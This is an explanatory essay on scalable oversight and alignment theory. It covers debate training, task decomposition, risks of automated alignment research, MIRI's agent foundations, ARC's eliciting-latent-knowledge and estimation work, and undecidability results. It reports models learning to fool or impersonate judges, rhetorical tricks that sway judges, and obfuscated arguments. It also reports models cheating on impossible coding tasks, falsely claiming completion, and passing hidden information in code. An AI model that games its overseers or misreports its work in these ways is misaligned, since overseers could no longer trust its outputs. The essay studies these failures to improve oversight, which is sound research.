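In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than the truth, because an opponent can point to the weakest step in an argument and the judge then has to check only that step.

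The most encouraging training result so far came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. It went like this:

1. The model reasons about a problem in private and then writes out a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, reads the solution and argues against it within a word limit.
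3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. When they trained the model without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, whose approval kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic.

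Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but they measure the gap from the model trained without a critic. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own score, here 66.7%, which would give about 76% with the critic and 56% without.

Two percentage points is a small gain. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which matters more because on a real fuzzy task, nobody could see accuracy start to fall and know when to stop training.

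### When a critic helps and when it misleads

The word limit was essential. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. But a 150-word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

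Even without training, debate doesn't always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested it on programming problems and logic puzzles, using five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the judge was 7 to 16 points better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when it heard only from the model that wrote the answer. In the other two, debate didn't help. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the unsuccessful pairs, so five pairs can't show which condition matters more.

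A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Jacob Pfau, a co-founder of the alignment research organisation Resolution, similarly found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little except in one programming set-up. The benefit may therefore come more from getting extra opinions than from the contest between debaters.

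People seem to gain something from debate too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, made no significant difference. Each question had only two options, so debate took the judges from below chance to slightly above it. Weighted group voting reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

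Debaters can also win with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The team had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary trick would probably have a smaller effect. However, training rewards debaters for finding tricks that work, so the selected tricks may be a better guide to how trained debaters would sway judges. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI has also found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's consistent biases.

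### Arguments too complicated to refute

Early experiments with human debaters, which Irving described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, revealed a deeper problem. Beth Barnes's team at OpenAI had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the subject. The team found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and blocked them one at a time, until they found one they couldn't block.

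The dishonest debater would build a long argument in which one part was wrong, but neither debater knew which. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake could point to it. Irving calls these *obfuscated arguments* and says there is still no good solution. Researchers have since designed debate rules intended to reduce the problem, but he says nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that the oversight methods now in use will work at scale.

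Researchers can't test this properly with today's models. Irving says the models' accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. This is an unusual case where better models might make an alignment problem easier to study, even if they also make it more dangerous.

Existing formal guarantees assume a reliable checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that an efficient algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a few human judgments. If a person does the checking instead, any guarantee also depends on how often that person makes mistakes.

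### Splitting a task into parts

Task decomposition means dividing a question that is too hard to judge into smaller ones that people can answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version with human raters:

1. GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and gives its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. The program flags every answer with a confidence below 0.8.
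3. A person answers the flagged subtasks and can correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combines everything into a final answer.

The team used this on questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose by 25 points on reading comprehension, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual research, but it didn't improve on detecting deception, the task closest to alignment. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI was being deceptive. There were only about 30 deception questions, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

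*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Decomposition raised the raters' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions the AI had got wrong. A method that showed raters three possible answers had a similar effect. On one dataset, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

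An overseer is useful mainly for catching the AI's mistakes, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. The raters also became less likely to recognise detailed plans for unsafe actions. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused these changes.

Other methods try to divide the work differently. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) drops the contest and tries to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines partial judgments for tasks beyond any single expert.

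In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggested training an assistant only on tasks that people can judge, using it to help them judge harder tasks, training a better assistant on those, and repeating the process. The difficulty, as he said at the time, is knowing when to trust an assistant whose own work people can't check directly.

Oversight probably becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in strength between the overseer and the supervised system grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, models oversight as a game between players of unequal strength. At a given gap, debate did best of the four games tried, but Elasky and colleagues note that success rates in all four fell as the supervised system got stronger. Oversight methods therefore have to keep improving to stay equally reliable.

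### How careful research could reach the wrong conclusion

Companies hope to use AI agents for more and more alignment research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Nobody can safely observe whether a very capable AI would cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to infer its safety from proxies.
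2. They have to combine many pieces of evidence, and some of these will be wrong for the same reason.
3. People consistently misjudge some of the work involved, so reviewers will keep missing certain kinds of error.
4. Agents trained to produce research that reviewers approve of will make fewer of the errors that reviewers catch, but not of the ones they miss.

A developer could therefore conclude from a large body of reviewed research that a model is safe when it isn't, and might discover the mistake only after deploying it.

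Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some future arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all. Agents will also produce far more research than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each result.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Such behaviour is fairly easy to catch here because the tasks are known to be impossible, but it would be harder to notice in an open-ended research project.

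### Five tests with one shared flaw

The premise about combining evidence is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer has five safety tests, and each one misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Five passes would be very reassuring.

Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from one shared flaw, such as relying on the model not realising that it is being tested. That flaw alone makes all five tests miss the model 10% of the time. They are far less likely to all miss it for separate reasons, so the total is still about 10%, roughly 300 times the first estimate.

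Each test is as accurate as before, so checking the tests one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help either. Ten independent tests would cut the chance of missing the model to about one in ten million, but with the shared flaw it would stay at 10%. The developer would have to find the flaw or design a test without it.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

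Existing oversight methods don't solve this. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, which are easy to put back together. The probabilities in a safety assessment are harder to combine because they depend on one another, often in ways nobody has noticed. Engineers have tools for mapping such dependencies in other safety-critical systems, and these might help with the dependencies we already know about.

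Shi and colleagues found some direct evidence that AI systems share mistakes. They measured how far two sources' errors overlap, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people paired with either model scored 0.41. The two models come from different companies, so copies of one model would probably overlap even more. A human opinion may therefore add information that a second AI opinion doesn't, even when the person is no more accurate.

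### Whether checking is easier than doing

The premise that reviewers keep missing certain errors conflicts with a common reason for optimism, the idea that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Leike pointed out in his 2023 talk that people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. Once someone points to the line, a programmer can often confirm a bug they would never have found. Leike conceded that cryptography has exceptions, but claimed that the principle holds for alignment research.

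He also proposed a way to test it. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and measure whether AI assistance helps the evaluator find the flaw. In an experiment of this kind, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques from a model, though the effect was small. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

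The principle seems right for most research, but it doesn't answer the objection about errors that nobody points out. In the physics debates, the mistake might have been easy to confirm, but neither debater could find it. Training makes this worse, because an agent rewarded for convincing work will tend to produce work that is unusually hard to evaluate. Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research suggests this has begun. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

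### Rubrics and repeated experiments

Another reply is that researchers can measure progress without measuring safety directly. Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that they already do this in several areas, such as with PGR in weak-to-strong research. Elsewhere, they could write a detailed rubric, let agents optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to cheat. Agents could also try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Leike adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time on judgments of research taste, so automating everything else would still help a lot.

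These are good ways to get more useful research. Repeating an experiment catches lucky results and some coding errors. It doesn't catch a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares, so five replications by the same model can resemble the five tests above. A rubric covers only the faults its writers thought of.

Pfau, who also co-wrote the Bowkis paper, objects that judgment isn't a separate part of research that people can check on its own. An agent writing code for an experiment decides which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention. Most of these choices probably don't matter, but a reviewer may not know which ones do. The small share of time researchers spend on judgment is therefore a poor measure of how much damage bad judgment could do.

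### Whether human science is any better

Human researchers also share assumptions, seek approval and miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether. So the relevant question is whether automated research would be worse.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike sets the fairly modest goal of a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well more than they trust themselves. He expects that people can read and understand its work, because alignment is their own field. The model could then work out how to align more capable systems.

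Pfau replies that science works because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual researchers have good judgment. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, much of that protection would disappear. Carro and colleagues saw this on a small scale when judges discussed their answers. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

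Developers could keep some of this diversity by using models from different companies and leaving important reviews to people. They can also rerun an AI's experiments more easily than those of a human laboratory. It's plausible that automated research would contain more undetected errors than human research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue for this without measuring it, and nobody seems to have compared the two rates.

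### Experiments with known answers

Measuring those errors requires tasks that are hard for the overseer but have an answer the researchers know. One source is work that specialists can judge and other people can't, an approach that Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried early on. Another is research that people finished after a model's training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments using such tasks:

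- Give an agent the notes and code from a half-finished project, and compare how it continues with what the human researchers did.
- Ask agents to forecast sets of related events, to see whether they combine correlated evidence correctly.
- Have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help.
- Train agents on an easier task and check whether the improvement carries over to a harder one with a known answer.
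- Have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, then score them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions.

These experiments would give researchers a score that they could improve with more effort, and Anthropic may have lacked such a score in 2025. But someone would still have to judge how well success on questions with known answers predicts success on questions without them, which is itself a hard fuzzy task.

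Part of this work can proceed in parallel. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described UK AISI's plan to split broad safety claims into smaller problems that different researchers could work on at once. Pfau and Irving have since left to help found Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The money is for finding obstacles to alignment as well as solutions.

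## Theory meant to hold for AI of any ability

Debate, classifier guards and behavioural tests could all stop working once models become capable enough, so some researchers have looked for theory that would apply to AI of any ability. The fullest record of this work comes from two small American non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

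Few people have tried to develop theory of this kind. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, lists as working directly on aligning superintelligence only ARC, probably Sequent (since renamed Resolution), parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, replied that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work, but his count included work on today's models.

### The questions MIRI asked

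MIRI started in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided he was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the attempt to work out precisely what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to act on them.

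Unlike the textbook rational agent, a real AI has limited time to think and is part of the world it reasons about. It may also meet copies of itself or build a successor. MIRI's researchers asked how such an agent should treat mathematical claims it hasn't had time to prove, when it could trust a successor smarter than itself, and why it would let people correct it.

They also asked what happens when programs can read one another's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Yudkowsky, Christiano and four others proved that two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system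 can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate", and it meets the condition because finding a proof of it would make both programs cooperate.

### How logical induction works

Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover unproved mathematics. It treats anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic as already certain of the trillionth digit of π, because the digit follows from the rules. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a way for a reasoner with limited time to assign sensible probabilities anyway. Their method, *logical induction*, works like a stock market:

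1. Each mathematical statement becomes a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The price is the probability, so 30 cents means 30%.
2. Every day, a slow theorem-proving program settles a few more statements.
3. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, each an efficient program that bets on the basis of past prices. It caps the amount each trader can lose.
4. It then sets prices at which the traders' combined bets would gain almost nothing, whichever way the unsettled statements turned out.

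The defining condition is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose one digit of π in ten is a 7, but shares in "this digit is a 7" keep selling for 30 cents. A trader who sold one share per digit would take in 30 cents and pay out 10 cents on average each time, so the total profit would grow without limit. The condition rules this out, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless an efficient program can find a pattern in the digits.

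This answered a well-posed question, but the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. A good way of assigning probabilities also doesn't determine what an AI will do with them. MIRI made clear progress on the theory of reasoning, but nobody could measure how much closer this brought us to aligned AI.

### MIRI's verdict on its own work

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in December 2020 that this research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. His verdict didn't cover agent foundations, and MIRI kept that team at the same size.

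MIRI's strategy update (2024) was more sweeping. MIRI admitted that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. It therefore made policy and communications its priorities, and now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and think we should find ways to make people smarter before anyone attempts technical alignment.

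Not everyone there agreed. In comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This and the gloomier view can both be right, since a team can change how people think about a problem without getting much closer to solving it.

One reader of the strategy update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly. Ten to 20 people is a small sample, but the point about sudden breakthroughs could be used to excuse any number of years without results.

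The effort has since shrunk. In a discussion of a 2024 newsletter from MIRI, a commenter reported that agent foundations still had no institution to host it and that a network for former staff had raised only small sums. A general theory of agents also looks less relevant now that developers have built language models largely by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

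The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started from a narrower problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines it as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond unnoticed by putting up a screen that shows a film of the room. The AI, which predicts how events will unfold, may well know that the diamond is gone.

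An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the AI's internal numbers and answers questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the right answer. But two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A *direct translator* reports what the AI knows, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, which is when people can't supply the right answer. More training examples of the same kind therefore can't separate them, and training may well favour the human simulator if it is the simpler program.

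ELK resembles weak-to-strong supervision, but ARC set a much stricter standard for success. It wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so it would reject a proposal if anyone could think of a single situation in which training produced a dishonest reporter.

### What 197 proposals achieved

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas too. Three of the exchanges went roughly like this:

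- *Reward answers that vary.* A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera picture is the same, so reward reporters whose answers depend on what the AI knows. But a reporter could use the AI's internal numbers as a random seed, and pick any story that fits the picture.
- *Reward answers that help a second AI with a task.* Honest answers should be more useful than random ones. But the reporter could pass on information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.
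- *Penalise sudden changes.* Suppose the thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator's answers would barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but a human simulator's would flip. However, if the AI stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" makes a small change to its internal numbers and a large change to the facts, so an honest reporter would change its answers suddenly as well.

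About 90% of the submissions fell into a few broad families, and most explored approaches ARC had already considered. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected. The money bought some new tricks and counterexamples and a clearer idea of which approaches fail, but no solution.

The competition shows how much work progress takes without a score. People had to judge every entry by argument, and ARC admits it made many fuzzy judgement calls. The competition doesn't show that ELK is impossible in practice, because ARC never claimed that its worst cases would occur.

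### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now trying to calculate a network's average output from its weights, a problem on which it can score answers. The usual method is *sampling*, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows that if one attaches a catastrophe detector to the network, the average output becomes an estimate of how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Sampling is poor at estimating this because a very rare failure may never turn up in the sample.

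Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports the first clear success. An MLP is a simple kind of neural network made of successive layers. The method goes like this:

1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, which here follow a bell curve.
2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate the distribution of the numbers that reach each unit.
3. Work out what each unit does to that distribution. These units turn negative numbers into zero and leave the rest alone. If the incoming numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.
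4. Repeat for each later layer, keeping track of the main ways in which the numbers depart from independent bell curves.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get the typical error down to ε. Each run takes about n² operations if each layer has n units, so the total is about n²/ε². ARC's method takes about n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n for wide enough networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. For rare events, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using roughly the computation needed for N samples, which would probably have included no such event.

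The networks had random weights, though, so they hadn't learned anything. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with the inductive step still to come.

The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but ARC only found the details that made it work after it reoriented its research around beating sampling. The abstract programme seems to have sped up once it had a number to improve. Outsiders can now work on part of it. The blogger jamesrahenry describes an ARC competition on this kind of estimation, with more than $150,000 in prizes over two phases.

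### What ARC still can't state precisely

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from the Alignment Research Center, calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend it to transformers, the networks behind language models, while another worked on a very different kind of computation.

Other parts of the plan are much less developed. ARC wants to monitor a network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. It doesn't want to rely on the finished weights, because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. But the researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure. ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good answer for the wrong reasons, which could help against deception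 and reward hacking, but nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He says the programme rests on two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he puts at less than even odds. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. This is an advantage over MIRI's programme, where it was hard to say what result would have justified stopping.

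### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares has a more general explanation for slow progress. He says alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large won't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a strong vision sets off in a new direction. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double one visionary's speed, but Soares tried several ways of getting a group of visionaries to lead research in the same direction, and none worked.

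Soares illustrates the worry with a toy model in which every visionary would succeed, but only after 30 years on their own path. A hundred visionaries who start today would then take 30 years, just as long as one would. He calls the model crappy, since real paths differ in length.

The main objection is that research involves luck. Suppose each path takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year. With n independent paths, the first success then comes after an average of 30/n years. Ten visionaries would need three years on average, the same as if their efforts had added up perfectly. But suppose every path also needs at least ten years of study, followed by 20 years of luck on average. The first of ten visionaries then succeeds after an average of 10 + 20/10 = 12 years. Both estimates assume the paths are independent, and paths that share a mistaken assumption will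 fail together.

The same arithmetic applies to people who do work together. Take a project with four years of strictly serial work, plus 36 researcher-years that people can divide among themselves:

years needed = 4 + 36 ÷ number of people

Nine people take eight years and 36 people take five. Quadrupling the team therefore saves three years, but it raises the total labor from 72 researcher-years to 180 if everyone is employed throughout. No team, however large, can finish in under four years, so starting a year earlier can be worth more than hiring dozens of people.

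Critics also blame habits that the field could change. Academic journals require researchers to build on earlier work, whereas the online forums where much alignment theory appears tend to reward people for inventing their own frameworks. Even visionaries who ignore one another may add a little to collective progress, because newcomers can learn from their failed approaches.

ARC's experience suggests that whether researchers' work adds up depends on how well defined the question is. The ELK entrants mostly repeated one another's ideas. People working on estimators can divide up the types of network, and ARC says it still learns something important from each new type. Soares's view may therefore apply only to people who disagree on what the problem is, not to those working on the same precise question.

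AI agents would still face limits on how much research can be done in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the benefit of extra researchers depends on tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Agents can share code and notes instantly, which should help a lot. But copies of one model have similar biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

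### What AI has proved

AI can now do much of the proving. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a chronology. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days because of a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

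Less famous problems are now cheap to attempt. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave models 100 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, with a budget of up to $200 for each. The models proved or disproved between 29% and 44% of them.

The results so far are small, though one would expect rapid progress if alignment theory were mainly short of people who can prove theorems. The clearest result concerns Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time to search for proofs, which matters for the cooperating programs above. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem, and a version of it now has a computer-checked proof in Lean. The same project also produced an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

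These results refine or extend existing theory. No AI system appears to have solved ELK or shown how to extend ARC's estimates to trained networks. It may be too early to expect either, since the strongest mathematical results are only weeks or months old. Christiano says language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to lead that effort.

### Stating the question

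A more pessimistic explanation is that alignment theory lacks good questions more than it lacks proofs. The Riemann hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859, though no one has proved it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) can't yet be given to a theorem prover because there is no agreed formal definition of what a model "knows".

David Africa (2026) makes this argument in general terms in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He thinks the main bottleneck is *formalisation*, turning a vague concern into a precise question researchers can tackle, along with judging which questions matter. He says three of the five research agendas he considered explicitly lack the right crisp questions. In March 2026 he expected AI to make formalisation perhaps twice as fast, with no bigger jump within 18 months, though he calls the quantitative evidence thin. He also expected AI to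 take 6 to 12 months longer to automate mathematics than experimental work. That now looks too cautious, so AI may also learn to formalise sooner than he thinks.

Ordinary mathematics shows how much can go wrong at this stage. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) concerns a method for solving systems of equations. The researchers first reduced their question to a simpler one, finding the largest value of a number α that satisfies a certain inequality. A value of 1 would have answered the original question, but the best possible value turned out to be only about 0.75. An AI proof came close to that value, but no prover, however good, could have answered the original question through this reduction. The researchers later also found an ambiguity in the prompt for the full problem. Liu describes a related dispute over a September result about fluid flow, in which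 critics questioned whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians meant.

A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem captures the worry behind it. Mathematicians are less exposed to this problem because they usually know roughly what they mean by an informal statement. A researcher who formalises "the model is not deceiving us" could prove the theorem and still miss a form of deception that nobody thought of. Even when the meaning is clear, writing checkable questions takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* pairs unsolved mathematics problems with programs that check the answers, and says its main cost is paying mathematicians to write the problems and programs.

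AI is already helping with this stage. In July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in mathematics for AI safety while Levine slept. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and those that passed became the start of a public list. This shows that precise questions are no longer scarce. It is less clear whether they are the right questions, because judging relevance is a fuzzy task.

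More mathematicians may help to judge them. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him saying that he is trying to direct other people into the field.

ARC's goal of beating sampling on trained networks is already fairly precise but lacks a method, so formalisation isn't the only bottleneck. Formalisation does seem to be what's missing for ELK and for detecting good answers that arise for the wrong reasons.

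If finding the right question is the serial part of the work, better provers will help less than their record suggests. In the earlier example, even if AI did all 36 researcher-years of shared work overnight, the four serial years would remain. If AI also doubled the speed of the serial work, as Africa guesses it might for formalisation, two years would remain. Christiano thinks this kind of work should start now because, if current methods fail, he expects people to be able to delay dangerous AI by months or years rather than decades.

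## General guarantees and agreed values

Theorems seem to rule out ever achieving two of alignment's most ambitious goals. One is a general guarantee that an AI system will behave well on every input. The other is a single target that captures what people want. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses both sets of results to argue that nobody will solve alignment once and for all.

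A theorem holds only under its assumptions, though, and developers can avoid many of the assumptions behind these ones.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Good average behaviour isn't enough if one failure could be disastrous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. The ideal tool would read any AI program and decide whether it will ever cause harm.

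No such checker can exist, for a reason that goes back to Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop (the *halting problem*). Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that reads a program's code, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

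In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to other questions about what programs do. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes a user's files. It would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program that runs P on x in a sandbox, where P can't touch the files, and afterwards deletes them.
3. Give the new program to the checker.

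The new program deletes the files only if P stops. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no program can always decide. The same argument works for any behaviour that some programs show and others don't. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply it to alignment and conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

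The proof assumes a checker that must handle every possible program, including programs that may run forever, but developers can choose which programs they deploy. Engineers have proved that one particular kernel, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that such proofs are consistent with the theorem. Melo and colleagues suggest building AI from a fixed set of operations that are proven to be aligned, and requiring it always to stop. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a system, but it's hard to see how to do this with today's models, because a single multiplication inside a neural network is neither aligned nor misaligned.

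### Checking a neural network

A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. But *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that certifying such a network's alignment over all inputs is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable.

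Many networks, including the ones ARC studied, use units that pass on only positive numbers. If we know which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the calculation is simple and easy to check. But with 300 units, there are up to 2^300 possible combinations of units passing numbers on. That is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

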